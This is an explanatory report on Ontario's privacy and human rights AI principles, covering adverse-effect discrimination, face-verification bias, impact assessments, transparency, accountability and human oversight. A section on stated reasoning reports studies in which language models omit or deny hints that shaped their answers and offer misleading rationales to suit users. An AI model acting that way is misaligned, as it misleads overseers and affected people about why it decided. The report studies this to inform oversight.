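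The ministry's reply to the auditor covers blocking sites and training but includes no plan to detect personal information in uploads. The ministry may still be unable to tell when an employee uploads such information to a site it has not yet blocked.

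## Human rights affirming: equality in effect, not identical treatment

The human rights principle concerns who is harmed by an AI system's mistakes and who benefits from the system. IPC and OHRC want institutions to prevent and remedy discrimination, including by adjusting training data when monitoring reveals bias. This applies even to "pseudonymous or anonymous data". Privacy law stops applying once a city has properly de-identified its files, but the Human Rights Code has no such exemption. If a model built from de-identified files ranks disabled applicants too low, the city has the same human rights problem as if it had kept the names.

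### Substantive equality

Formal equality means applying the same rule to everyone. Canadian courts use a more demanding standard, substantive equality, which depends on how a rule affects people in their actual circumstances. A neutral rule or tool that puts people at a disadvantage on a protected ground, such as sex or disability, can amount to adverse impact discrimination (some courts say "adverse effects").

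The Supreme Court of Canada accepted this idea in *Ontario Human Rights Commission v. Simpsons-Sears* (1985). The Ontario department store required its full-time sales clerks to work Friday evenings and Saturdays. Theresa O'Malley lost her full-time position after she joined a church whose Sabbath overlapped with those shifts. The court found discrimination even though the store had meant her no harm, because human rights law exists to relieve the people affected, not to punish.

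That reasoning matters for AI because hardly any biased system would be unlawful if claimants had to prove a motive. Software has no intentions, and a company that trains a hiring tool on old résumés seldom wants to exclude women.

The closest older case to a dispute over a modern scoring tool is the 1999 Meiorin decision, which concerned a running test. British Columbia required its forest firefighters to run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. Tawney Meiorin, who had already done the job well, missed the time by 49 seconds and lost her position. About two-thirds of male applicants passed on their first attempts, compared with 35 percent of women. The court ruled for Meiorin because the province had not shown that a firefighter needed to meet that time to work safely.

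In *Kanyinda* (2026), the court applied the same thinking to a Quebec rule that kept refugee claimants out of subsidized daycare. York University's *Beyond Neutrality* (2026) describes the rule as neutral on its face, since it excluded fathers and mothers alike. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief*, the rule affected women more strongly because they are more likely to have main responsibility for children and need affordable care in order to work. The court extended the subsidy to refugee claimants living in Quebec.

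### What each side has to prove

The test for most human rights complaints comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012). A claimant must show that:

1. they have a characteristic that the law protects;
2. they suffered an adverse impact in an area the law covers, such as a job or a public service; and
3. the characteristic was a factor in that impact.

It only has to be one factor. Ontario's Human Rights Tribunal uses the same three steps. Riverview Legal's *Systemic Discrimination (Meaning)* quotes a 2024 case against a retirement home in which the Tribunal applied them.

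If the claimant succeeds, the burden shifts to the organization to justify what it did. Under *Meiorin*, it must show that it adopted its rule for a purpose connected to the work or service, that it honestly believed the rule was necessary, and that it could not accommodate the claimant without undue hardship. In Ontario, undue hardship depends on cost, outside sources of funding, and health and safety. Organizations must bear some hardship, and a large ministry must bear more than a small clinic.

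*Moore* shows how this defence can fail. Jeffrey Moore had severe dyslexia, and his school district closed the centre that could have taught him to read, so his family paid for a private school. The district cited a budget crisis, but it had kept an outdoor school that cost about as much and had never studied what else it could offer students like him. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a district cannot claim it had no choice without at least considering the alternatives. An institution that buys an AI tool without looking at alternatives would have the same difficulty defending its decision.

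The district also wanted the court to compare Jeffrey only with other students who had special needs. The court refused, warning that this could lead to a "separate but equal" approach, under which a district could cut every special needs program and treat all those students equally badly. Similarly, a ministry couldn't defend a faulty face check by saying that everyone it wrongly rejects gets the same office appointment, because those people should be compared with everyone who wants the service.

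Under the Charter's slightly different test, the claimant must show that a law or government action has a disproportionate impact on a protected group and that it reinforces, perpetuates or worsens a disadvantage. The government can then try to justify the law or action as a reasonable limit. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Fraser v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2020), about federal police officers who shared jobs while their children were young and could not buy full pension credit for the hours they gave up. Those officers were overwhelmingly women, and the Court ruled in their favour.

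*Fraser* also settled what evidence a claimant needs. Ideally, a claimant has evidence of both the group's circumstances and the rule's results, but a court may not need both. Slaw's *Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Adverse Effect Discrimination* (2020) explains that statistics sometimes help, and that sometimes the impact is "apparent and immediate". Few people could see an AI system's impact that way, because a person the software rejects sees only one result, while the institution or its vendor has the error rates.

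Adverse effects claims have been harder to win than these cases may suggest. Koshan and Watson Hamilton (2020) point out that the court recognized adverse effects discrimination under the Charter in 1989, yet only two such claims succeeded there before *Fraser*. In *R. v. Sharma* (2022), a narrow majority rejected another such claim because the claimant had not shown that the law itself contributed to the unequal impact. Complainants under the Code generally have to prove less, but someone with no access to test results could still lose at the third step.

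### One threshold, unequal errors

Face-matching software compares a live image with the photo on an identity document and produces a similarity score. The operator picks a threshold, and anyone who scores below it fails the check. Suppose a ministry sets the threshold at 80 out of 100 for everybody, and 10,000 genuine users from each of two ethnic groups try to sign in. Perhaps because the vendor trained the software mostly on faces from Group A, people in Group B get slightly lower scores:

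| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 100 | 400 |
| Error rate | 1% | 4% |

The ministry has treated everyone identically, but people in Group B are four times as likely to lose access. An overall average could hide this difference. If Group B made up only 5 percent of 20,000 users, the software would wrongly reject 190 people from Group A and 40 from Group B. That is 1.15 percent of all users, a rate that would probably satisfy a manager who saw no other figure.

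A user from Group B who missed a benefit payment would have a good case under *Moore*. To defend itself, the ministry would need to show why it could not reduce the gap, and it has several options:

| Possible fix | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the threshold for everybody | Fewer wrongful rejections in both groups | More impostors get through |
| Lower it only for Group B | Could bring Group B's rate down to 1% | The software must know or guess each user's ethnicity, and people in Group B become easier to impersonate |
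| Retrain on more faces from Group B | Deals with the likely cause | Takes time and the vendor's cooperation |
| Have staff quickly check every rejection | Most genuine users get in | People in Group B still need the extra check four times as often |

The example helps interpret the principle's most puzzling sentence, that institutions "should avoid the uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups". Taken literally, this would rule out a single setting for nearly any public service, because the public is always diverse. But IPC and OHRC go on to warn only that uniform use "may" result in discrimination. In their letter to the head of the civil service, they explain that without this guidance, people might "inadvertently equate uniform treatment with substantive equality".

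Under the Principles, then, it is a mistake to assume that a setting is fair because it is the same for everyone. A ministry could reasonably keep a single threshold if it measures error rates by group, finds them close, and offers another means of access to people who need it. If it has never measured those rates, it cannot defend the threshold on the grounds that it applies equally to everyone.

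### The objection to different treatment

Some people will object that the caution encourages what the Code forbids. Suppose the ministry lowers the threshold to 75 for Group B. A man from Group A who scores 78 fails the check, while a man from Group B with the same score passes, only because of their ethnicity.

Canadian law does not treat every such distinction as discrimination. The Code allows special programs that relieve hardship or disadvantage, and section 15(2) of the Charter does the same for governments. The Law Commission of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment* (2024) gives the example of a program to hire and promote women in technology jobs. The law sometimes requires different treatment. A clinic that uses an app to sort patients by urgency, for example, may have to offer another method to someone whose disability prevents them from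 using the app.

This answer is limited because the Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission warn that exceptions are rare and that organizations should not assume they qualify. A separate threshold for each ethnic group would be hard to defend if better training data could close the gap without sorting anyone by ethnicity. The objection is therefore a strong argument against separate thresholds but only a weak one against the caution itself, because most of the remedies apply to everyone and help one group more.

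### The Document Verification Service

All this applies to Ontario's Document Verification Service, an online face-verification service that the payments company Interac supplies to the government. As of September 2025, the government had not announced a launch date. It expects people to use the service later for social assistance and health programs, where a wrongful rejection could do serious harm.

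The vendor had tested it on only 214 people, and a separate test for detecting fakes left out everyone aged 31 to 50 and everyone over 70. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had not challenged these gaps. The ministry had no plan for more representative testing or for monitoring bias after launch. It had also bought a proprietary product whose decision process was hidden, so officials could not inspect the software for bias.

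Even a perfect result in the 214-person test would prove little about small groups. A group that makes up 5 percent of the sample has about 11 people. If the software wrongly rejects members of that group at a true rate of *p*, the chance that it accepts all 11 is (1 − *p*)¹¹, which equals 5 percent when *p* is about 24 percent. A perfect result for those 11 people is therefore compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with software that wrongly rejects almost one in four members of the group.

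Only about five people in that group would be women, and finding no errors among five people is compatible with a true error rate of up to 45 percent. This matters legally because the Supreme Court of Canada noted in *Kanyinda* that people within one protected group may face different challenges depending on their other characteristics.

The ministry would need about 425 people from each group to have a good chance of telling a 4 percent error rate from a 1 percent rate. A random sample would have to include about 8,500 people to find that many from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population. It would be far cheaper to deliberately recruit extra people from small groups. The Directive's requirement for "representative" data can mislead here, because a representative sample of 214 people would include only 11 from a group of that size.

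The service asks people to smile or move their face to prove that they are real, which someone with facial paralysis may be unable to do. Larger samples would not solve this problem. That person needs another way to prove their identity, even if the software works well for others.

The ministry accepted the recommendation to check vendors' tests. It reports that its rollout plan now includes alternatives such as in-person service, which would help people the software rejects, and testing with diverse users. It also refers to grounding AI systems in "curated, OPS-approved data sources" (OPS is the Ontario Public Service). That may make a chatbot more accurate, but it's hard to see how it would help software that compares faces. The auditor found that the ministry lacked the evidence to know whether the service discriminates.

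### Protesters and surveillance

Governments must also respect the Charter rights to free expression, peaceful assembly and association. IPC and OHRC write that AI systems should not "unduly target" people who join protests or social movements, and that governments should not put marginalized communities under "excessive surveillance" that makes people reluctant to meet or organize.

Greater accuracy reduces the harm in most of this section's cases, but it can increase the harm when police use facial recognition at a protest. Suppose police film 5,000 people at a peaceful march and match every face against a database of driver's licence photos. If the software makes no mistakes, the police get a complete list of who attended. People who fear being on such a list, perhaps because they have insecure immigration status, may stay home next time.

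The words "unduly" and "excessive" leave room for some surveillance. Police who use the software to identify one person filmed setting fire to a car have a much stronger case than police who scan the whole crowd. The two watchdogs don't say at what point between these cases surveillance becomes unacceptable. The Charter doesn't set an exact point either, since it allows governments to place reasonable limits on rights if they can justify them.

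The concern about marginalized communities also applies to software that decides where police patrol. Two neighbourhoods might each have 100 offences a year, but police notice 10 in the first and 20 in the second because they patrol the second twice as much. Software that learns from those records will rate the second neighbourhood as twice as dangerous and send more patrols there, which will produce more records. The Charter passage gives residents some protection that the rules on review and opting out do not.

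The Charter binds only "government and governmental actors", so it doesn't cover everyone the Principles address. Ontario courts have generally treated universities as outside the Charter. A university that used cameras to identify student protesters might therefore be subject only to privacy law and, if it singled out a group the Code protects, to the Code.

### How the human rights impact assessment works

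The OHRC's main practical tool for finding discrimination is the impact assessment it wrote with the Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body. According to the Law Commission's *LCO HRIA backgrounder* (2025), the idea came from a 2022 report on accountable AI, and the Canadian Human Rights Commission helped develop the assessment. Any public or private organization can use it. Part A has 26 questions that sort a system into one of six categories, and Part B covers ways to reduce harm.

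Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants and choose whom to interview.

1. **Purpose.** The company writes down what the software is for, whom it could harm and what the alternatives are, such as having two recruiters read every résumé.
2. **Risk.** The rankings influence decisions, and employment is an area that human rights law covers. That is enough to make the system high-risk. (Everyday tools such as text editors do not count as influencing decisions.)
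3. **Different results.** Before launch, the company runs the software on 1,000 old applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. It picks 150 men (25 percent) and 50 women (12.5 percent). Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in 100,000 tries. The company then checks which factors the software relies on and finds that it penalizes gaps in employment, which are more common among women because they more often take time off to care for children.
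4. **Exceptions.** The software is not a special program, and the company has no evidence that people with gaps do worse work.
5. **Accommodation.** The company checks whether applicants with disabilities can use the system. Two further questions deal with children, whom this system does not affect.
6. **Result.** The software belongs in the most serious category, and the company should consider limiting its use or abandoning it.

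The company then works through Part B, which covers internal procedures, disclosure and data quality, consultation with affected communities, and testing. Suppose it retrains the software without the employment gaps, and the new version picks 125 men (20.8 percent) and 75 women (18.8 percent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small, though the company should keep checking.

This comparison has no official cut-off. The Law Commission of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission write that the pattern must be significant and not due to chance, but that no percentage of discrimination is acceptable. Without a cut-off, companies can't design software to fall just inside it, but they are also unsure how small a gap has to be before they can stop working on it.

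An organization that can't tell whether its system discriminates should generally take the same steps as if it did. The Document Verification Service would be in this position, based on the evidence the auditor saw. An organization also can't use as a defence that privacy law kept it from collecting the data it needed, so the conflict between bias testing and data minimization is riskier to ignore.

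The form calls for a new assessment within 90 days of a material change, so a faulty update could run for three months before anyone examined it. More seriously, its scoring is partly backwards. Question 21 is whether the system's different treatment negatively affects people. A "yes" makes discrimination more likely, yet it can place the system in the category for permitted exceptions. The guidance under question 22 is also reversed, because it treats the lack of a justifiable reason as a sign that there is probably no discrimination. Completing the form does not protect a company from liability, so one that followed these instructions could get a reassuring result and still have no defence. It would do better to apply the test from *Moore* at that stage.

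### AI in hiring

Patricia DeGuire, the OHRC's chief commissioner, told Global News that her organization had flagged AI in employment as a growing risk because of indirect discrimination. Hiring tools are prone to it because they often learn from a company's past choices. If the company hired mostly white men, the software may learn to look for applicants who resemble them. Even with names and photos removed, it may treat playing competitive sports as a proxy for being a man.

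An employer is responsible for the result even if it bought the software and did not know about the bias. Larger Ontario employers must tell applicants about the AI in their job postings, but doing so does not remove this responsibility.

Employers also have to decide what counts as a fair result. The assessment lists several statistical measures of fairness, which can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a trade licence, which 50 of the men and 25 of the women hold. Software that picks every licensed applicant and nobody else gives qualified men and women an equal chance, a standard known as equal opportunity. But it fails demographic parity, which requires the same share of men and women to be picked. Canadian law has not adopted either measure as its test. The legal question would probably be whether the job really needs the licence, which statistics can't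 determine.

### Prices set for one person

In autumn 2026 the OHRC applied the same reasoning to private sellers that use surveillance pricing. It warned that discriminatory impact, not the seller's intention, determines whether individualized prices break the Code, as Dino reported. Its hypothetical examples were a woman who pays more than men for a late-night ride, a person with a mobility disability who pays more for food delivery, and an Asian customer who pays more for decorations before Lunar New Year.

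The fare could violate the Code even if the company never recorded anyone's sex. Its software might learn which customers accept high fares after midnight and charge them more. If those customers are mostly women who don't feel safe walking or waiting for a bus, sex would be a factor in what they pay. The company would not show that it needs to charge women more by saying that it charges whatever each customer will accept, since that only describes its pricing method.

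Such a case would be hard to start, because customers rarely see what others pay. The federal privacy commissioner told members of Parliament on 23 November that his office had received no complaints about algorithmic pricing (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada to the Standing Committee*, 2026), but this is weak evidence that no business uses it. His office plans to consult experts and then publish guidance on how privacy law applies.

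The Code would not prohibit every unfair price. Poverty is not a protected ground in Ontario, and receiving public assistance is a protected ground only in housing. If a store charged more to customers who seemed desperate, those customers would have a human rights claim only if the practice also disadvantaged them on a ground such as race, age or disability.

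## Transparent and accountable: explaining a system and answering for it

A shopper cannot challenge a price without knowing that software set it for them alone, and a patient cannot challenge a four-hour wait without knowing that software rated their case as minor. The transparency principle covers what people should be able to learn about an AI system. The accountability principle covers who answers for the system and what others can do when it goes wrong.

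### The four parts of transparency

The IPC and OHRC want AI systems to be visible, understandable, explainable and traceable. Each is a separate duty, though the words overlap in everyday English. Suppose a hospital buys a triage tool for its emergency department. The tool uses the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs to suggest an urgency level from 1 (see immediately) to 5 (can wait). The nurse sets the final level.

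| Part | What the institution owes | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A public account of the system over its whole life, and notice to people who deal with it | Publish a page on the tool's purpose, data sources and effects, with its impact assessments, and post a notice at the triage desk |
| Understandable | Knowledge of how the technology works and why it may make errors | Keep the vendor's technical description and a list of known weak spots, such as patients who speak through an interpreter |
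| Explainable | An account of how and why the system produced an output, pitched to the audience | Tell a patient which facts the tool used and why it suggested level 4 |
| Traceable | The ability to assemble a thorough record of the system | Keep version numbers, a description of the training data, error rates, and each suggestion beside the nurse's decision |

The public account has to cover where any personal data came from and how the outputs may affect people. The Auditor General of Ontario published a much less detailed list in an appendix, giving the ministry, purpose, vendor and launch date of six important government systems. One project on the list will use AI to summarize survey responses from civil servants, sorted by job type. The entry omits what data trained the model and whether the summaries could affect anyone's position, although the Principles call for both.

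Institutions must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and identify "any information" the system has produced. The triage patient talks to a nurse, so the duty to disclose the interaction may not apply, but a screen showing the suggested level would have to be labelled. "Any" is probably too broad. If a hospital labelled every machine-translated sign and every email that software helped finish, people would soon ignore the labels. The hospital would do better to reserve prominent notices for AI that affects someone's care.

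A system can be understandable without being explainable. The hospital may know from testing that its tool underrates young people with strokes, and even that the training data included few of them, but still not know why the tool gave a particular 29-year-old a 4.

The list of records for traceability comes from a 2023 European Parliament study of AI in health care. It includes the type of algorithm, the hyper-parameters (settings that designers choose before training) and details of how people labelled the training data. The record "can include" these items but doesn't have to. A hospital that buys a finished product would struggle to meet a stricter requirement because it rarely gets this information.

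It is unclear how much of this record should be public. In their letter to the head of the civil service, the IPC and OHRC write that institutions should "publicly disclose how their AI systems operate", then describe the documentation separately. If the hospital published the exact phrases that raise a patient's urgency, some patients would learn to use them. So the hospital could reasonably publish the purpose, data sources and error rates, and keep the finer detail for regulators. The Principles allow explanations to vary in detail by audience, but they don't extend this to the public account.

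### Asking a system why

A patient who asks why the tool assigned level 4 may want to know which inputs led to that result, such as a normal temperature and an age of 34, or may want to know whether level 4 was right. A doctor can answer the second question by examining the patient, without knowing anything about the software. Under the Principles, institutions should describe "the rationale (why) behind the outputs", which most naturally means the inputs that led to the result.

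A simple tool's results are easy to explain. If it adds three points for chest pain, two for a heart rate above 120 and two for an age over 75, anyone can redo the sum to see exactly why a patient got a given score.

A large language model reaches its answer through billions of small calculations, none of which corresponds to a reason a patient would recognize. A nurse can type "why?" and get a fluent reply, but the model produces that reply by generating likely text, just as it produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such self-explanations are therefore unlikely to reflect real introspection. Models may also offer a coherent but misleading rationale because it suits the user. The paper adds that asking for an explanation can change the answer. A hospital that turns on an "explain" feature after testing may therefore get different urgency levels from those it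 tested.

Commercial secrecy can hide how even a simple model works. The government's rules require ministries to choose products that can describe their "reasoning and/or confidence", and the Auditor General of Ontario found that the face-verification service did not meet this requirement. Because of the "and/or", a product could comply by reporting that it is 74 percent confident, without giving any reasons. A confidence score may be nearly all there is to report when matching faces, but it would be close to useless for a tool that ranks patients.

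The IPC and OHRC say vendors "should" design and describe their systems so that buyers can understand how and why the systems produce their outputs. A hospital can rely on this only if it writes the requirement into the contract. Since the audit, the ministry has said it is formalizing what it expects of vendors on transparency and documentation.

### Experiments on stated reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that text may not fully explain why they gave the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint that points to a particular answer, picking out the cases in which the hint influenced the model, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions it. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

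*Lie to Me* (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models and collected 10,276 influenced cases. A separate AI model, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of them, so about three times in ten the reader would not have learned of it. The models varied widely, from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second scoring method gave noticeably different results:

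| Share of influenced cases that count as faithful | AI judge | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% |

The two methods even differ on which of the two OLMo models is more faithful. A vendor could truthfully advertise either method's figure, so a hospital would need to ask how the vendor measured it. The test also predates the leading models of late 2026.

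An explanation that denies an influence on a model's answer is worse than one that leaves it out. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and then gave answers that depended on the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning may be incomplete rather than false when it omits a hint that influenced the answer. Its experiment drew 128 responses to each question from three models and estimated how often at least one of several influenced responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's recommendation, the estimate for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, was close to 90 percent over 16 responses, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. When the hint was a pattern of black squares or was in the question's metadata, drawing more responses made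 little difference. Asking repeatedly therefore sometimes reveals an influence that a single answer left out, but it seems to work least well for influences that a person would also overlook.

The difference between an incomplete explanation and a false one matters less to a patient than to a researcher. Suppose an earlier nurse wrote "frequent visitor" in the file, and this lowers the urgency the tool suggests. The tool's stated reasons are a normal temperature and a steady pulse. Both are accurate, but the patient never learns about the remark that changed the result, which is the one thing worth challenging.

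The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which used a different test. Other AI models tried to predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they cut the predictors' errors by about a third.

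This result is compatible with the hint experiments. An explanation can describe what usually influences a model's output and still omit what influenced it in one case. The public account of a triage tool should describe the usual influences, but a patient at the desk needs to know what influenced the output in their own case. Buying a bigger model wouldn't reliably help, because the same study found no clear link between size and faithfulness among proprietary models, and only limited gains from stronger reasoning.

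None of these experiments took place in a hospital, and *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. A figure of 70 percent is not the chance that a given explanation is true. Still, the experiments show that a plausible rationale from a language model is not enough to satisfy the demand for a "why".

### Explanations an institution can still give

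An institution that cannot open up its model can still tell people a good deal:

- It can list the facts that went into the system. A patient may notice that the nurse recorded the wrong age.
- It can rerun the case with one fact changed. If deleting "frequent visitor" moves the patient from level 4 to level 3, the hospital has learned something about the cause that the tool's own account left out.
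- It can report how the system performs on similar people, for example that it underrates about 4 in 100 patients with abdominal pain.
- The nurse can give her own reasons for accepting the suggestion. If she really made the decision, those are the reasons that count.

Rerunning the case is the most useful of these, but the hospital needs the same version of the model, which the vendor may have replaced. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so staff should run each version of the case several times. And two facts may have decided the level together, in which case removing either one alone could leave it unchanged.

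None of this fully meets the wording that institutions "must be able to describe" the rationale. Read strictly, it would bar most large language models from any decision about a person. That rule is defensible for the rent subsidy, where a short list of income rules would work nearly as well and applicants need reasons in order to appeal. It is harder to defend in an emergency department if the unexplained tool misses fewer heart attacks than the explainable one. Many patients would prefer the safer tool, as long as a nurse examined them and could overrule it. The Principles rank accuracy and transparency equally, so they don't determine which tool to choose, but a hospital that chooses the unexplained one should at least record why.

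### Roles, records and complaints

Accountability requires such a record, among other things. The IPC and OHRC also want clearly defined roles, documented choices about how an institution designs and applies a system, and risk assessments before use. The assessments should cover privacy, human rights (for which the OHRC has its own form) and the algorithm. Somebody must also be responsible for overseeing the system and, if necessary, switching it off.

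The Ontario government had assigned roles for only part of this work. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, senior officials in each ministry identify a need for AI, assess the risks and help fill in a workbook showing how the project complies with the government's rules. A steering committee, formed in December 2024, then reviews the risks and performance measures and endorses the project, and a council of technology executives approves it. The ministry had set no roles, guidelines or timelines for tracking projects after endorsement.

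This is a serious omission because the most important faults often appear after launch. Three sets of officials could confirm that a project had looked sound on paper, but nobody would be responsible for noticing if it stopped working.

The triage tool shows why design choices should be documented. Its designers can set it to rate patients as urgent more readily, which catches more heart attacks but lengthens the queue for everyone else. If a patient dies after waiting at level 4, the family will want to know who chose the setting and what the hospital knew about the trade-off. Without a record, the vendor and the hospital can each say the other was responsible for the setting.

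Institutions also need a way to receive questions, freedom-of-information requests and challenges to the use of AI in a decision. The Principles set no deadline for a reply, so a form that reaches the privacy office three weeks after an emergency department visit would satisfy the wording. It would not help a patient in pain, who needs to be able to challenge the decision within minutes by asking the nurse to reassess.

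The right of recourse extends to groups. When a choice about design or application affects a particular community, its members should be "meaningfully informed" and able to challenge both the choice and any outputs. Suppose the hospital tests its tool only on notes of visits in English. A francophone organization could object to that decision before anyone gets a wrong level. But the two bodies don't explain who may speak for a community, or what the hospital must do if the objection is sound. The closest they come is advising institutions to carry out any corrections that an independent oversight body directs.

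### Whistleblowers

Staff often learn of a problem before outsiders can. The Principles call for ways to report a system that breaks "legal, technical, or policy requirements", including to an independent oversight body, without fear of reprisal. This goes well beyond the existing protection for people who report a breach of privacy law. For example, a nurse who sees the tool repeatedly underrate patients with sepsis has found a safety problem that may not involve a privacy breach.

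Her protection would also depend on whether the hospital had written down a technical requirement for the tool, such as a maximum share of underrated patients. Without one, the tool would have broken no technical requirement, and her complaint might look like a difference of professional opinion.

The Principles extend this protection to "members of institutions", which seems to leave out the vendor's employees. An engineer at the vendor might know that the last update failed its tests, months before the hospital could find out. The hospital could fill part of this gap with a contract that requires the vendor to let its staff report safety problems directly and bars it from punishing them for doing so.

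### Three meanings of a human in the loop

IPC and OHRC also want a human in the loop, a phrase that people use for at least three arrangements.

| Arrangement | In the emergency department | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | A nurse accepts or changes every suggested level | She comes to trust the tool and stops checking |
| Monitoring | A quality manager compares levels with outcomes every week | The finding comes too late for last week's patients |
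| Being able to intervene | The nurse in charge can set the tool aside during a shift | Nobody notices that there is a reason to |

The Principles call for oversight throughout the life cycle and for "real-time intervention as needed". This covers monitoring and the ability to intervene, but does not require a person to approve every output, which would hardly be practical because the Principles also cover spam filters. The institution has to decide where approval is necessary based on the risks. For triage, a sensible hospital would want monitoring, the ability to intervene, and human approval of each output.

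Approval becomes impractical when software takes many steps on its own, because a clerk can't approve thousands of small actions a day. Urosevic reported that Parsons, the IPC's research director, warned in April 2026 that AI agents with too much autonomy might share personal information without control or change records against an organization's rules. The institution can instead restrict what the agent may do, for instance by letting it draft a change to a patient's file but not save it.

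### How well people catch errors

Having a person approve each output protects patients only if that person notices mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast images with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately gave wrong suggestions for 12 of the 40 images. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

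The participants were specialists doing their own job, and experience helped but did not solve the problem. The setting was artificial, with almost a third of the suggestions wrong. Staff might check even less in a department where the tool is nearly always right, because they would so rarely find an error.

The Californian study of AI scribes can't show how many errors doctors miss, because the physicians reviewed their own drafts and couldn't count errors they hadn't noticed. Ontario has relied on the same kind of review for its scribes. The confirmation step that the Auditor General of Ontario recommended would remind a hurried doctor to check the draft, but a click wouldn't prove that the doctor had checked it.

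### What meaningful oversight requires

The most detailed guidance on this comes from the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide association of privacy regulators, which adopted its *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) four months before the Principles appeared. The IPC co-sponsored the resolution, so it is a fair guide to what the IPC has in mind. The resolution is not binding, and the United States Federal Trade Commission abstained.

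It distinguishes oversight, which takes place throughout the decision process, from review, which happens afterwards at the request of the person affected. A decision without meaningful oversight counts as fully automated, even if an employee signed it. On that view, the city could not avoid the opt-out for its rent subsidy by pointing to caseworkers who barely look at low-scoring applications.

Whether oversight is meaningful depends on conditions that an emergency department could check:

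- The nurse can overrule the tool without fearing trouble for slowing the queue.
- She knows whether the level is a recommendation for her to judge or one input among several.
- She understands the tool's weak spots and her own tendency to trust it.
- She has enough time, a manageable workload and the relevant information in a usable form.
- She sees the suggestion before it affects the patient.
- Her managers judge her on how carefully she checked, not on how the case turned out.

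The organization remains responsible for the decision. The resolution also warns that oversight cannot make up for a badly designed system, which weakens the Ontario government's defence that doctors always review what the AI scribes write.

The Global Privacy Assembly suggests testing overseers by giving them wrong decisions, which it calls "secret shopping". The hospital might mix 50 wrong suggestions into simulated cases and find that nurses catch 35, or 70 percent. If the real tool underrates 40 patients a week, nurses would miss about 12 of them at that rate. With only 50 wrong suggestions in the test, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 percent, so nurses could miss between 8 and 18 patients a week.

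Using simulated cases is safer than planting errors among real patients, but nurses who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual, so the hospital should treat the 70 percent figure as optimistic.

Overseers should also record their decisions, especially when they reject what the system suggests. A cluster of rejections may point to a fault in the tool or in the overseers' judgment. If nurses keep raising the urgency of patients who complain loudly, they are adding a bias that the software may not have had. When a system makes too many decisions to check individually, the regulators accept reviewing samples instead. The city's monthly review of 100 low-scoring applications is one example.

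### A body that could enforce all six principles

The last and most ambitious demand in the Principles is that institutions be subject to review by an independent body "with authority to enforce this and the other AI principles" and to order corrections. This is effectively a request to the Legislature, since a hospital, for example, cannot create its own regulator.

No Ontario body has this authority today. The IPC can issue orders only under privacy or access law, the OHRC cannot issue orders, and the Human Rights Tribunal can act only on discrimination. The auditor general and the provincial ombudsman can only make recommendations, and the ombudsman has no jurisdiction over hospitals.

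Suppose the triage tool underrates 4 percent of patients in every group, handles their data lawfully and gives no usable reasons. The hospital would be falling short on validity, safety and transparency, but none of these bodies could order it to stop using the tool. Patients could sue for negligence, but only after being harmed.

Regulations under EDSTA could add some of the missing duties, such as documenting each phase of a system's use and telling people where to send questions. But the act also allows regulations to list information that need not be published and to exempt institutions in specified circumstances, so the legal duty of transparency could be much narrower than the Principles.

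A regulation almost certainly could not create the enforcing body. The act lets the government regulate how public bodies use AI and does not mention a regulator, inspections or orders. The Legislature would have to amend EDSTA or pass a new act that did several things:

1. Name the body and protect its independence, for example by having it report to the Legislature, as the IPC does.
2. Turn the principles into duties precise enough to enforce. An order to test a tool "regularly" would invite a dispute over what the word means, while a duty to test after every update would not.
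3. Let the body demand documents and run its own tests, including on products whose vendors claim secrecy.
4. Let it order an institution to correct, pause or stop using a system, with a right of appeal.
5. Give it a way to receive complaints from the public and protected reports from staff, including the staff of vendors.
6. Change two existing sections of EDSTA. One keeps a decision valid even if the institution broke the act in making it. The other lets any other provincial act or regulation prevail in a conflict.

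The Legislature has recently been willing to expand a watchdog's powers. It strengthened the IPC's oversight of provincial bodies through Bill 194, and Lexpert reports that it made similar reforms for municipal bodies in 2026 through Bill 97, a budget bill. Both bills concerned access and privacy, where the IPC already had a role, so giving a watchdog authority over the accuracy of a triage tool would be a larger step.

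The IPC is the obvious candidate because it already hears complaints, issues orders and employs technologists. But it has no particular expertise in emergency medicine, and a privacy regulator might be too reluctant to let institutions collect the sensitive data needed for bias testing. A new AI regulator could hire people with all the necessary expertise, but it would take years to set up and would overlap with both existing bodies. It would probably work best to give the IPC authority over testing, safety, explanation and governance, require it to consult the OHRC and outside experts, and leave findings of discrimination to the Tribunal.

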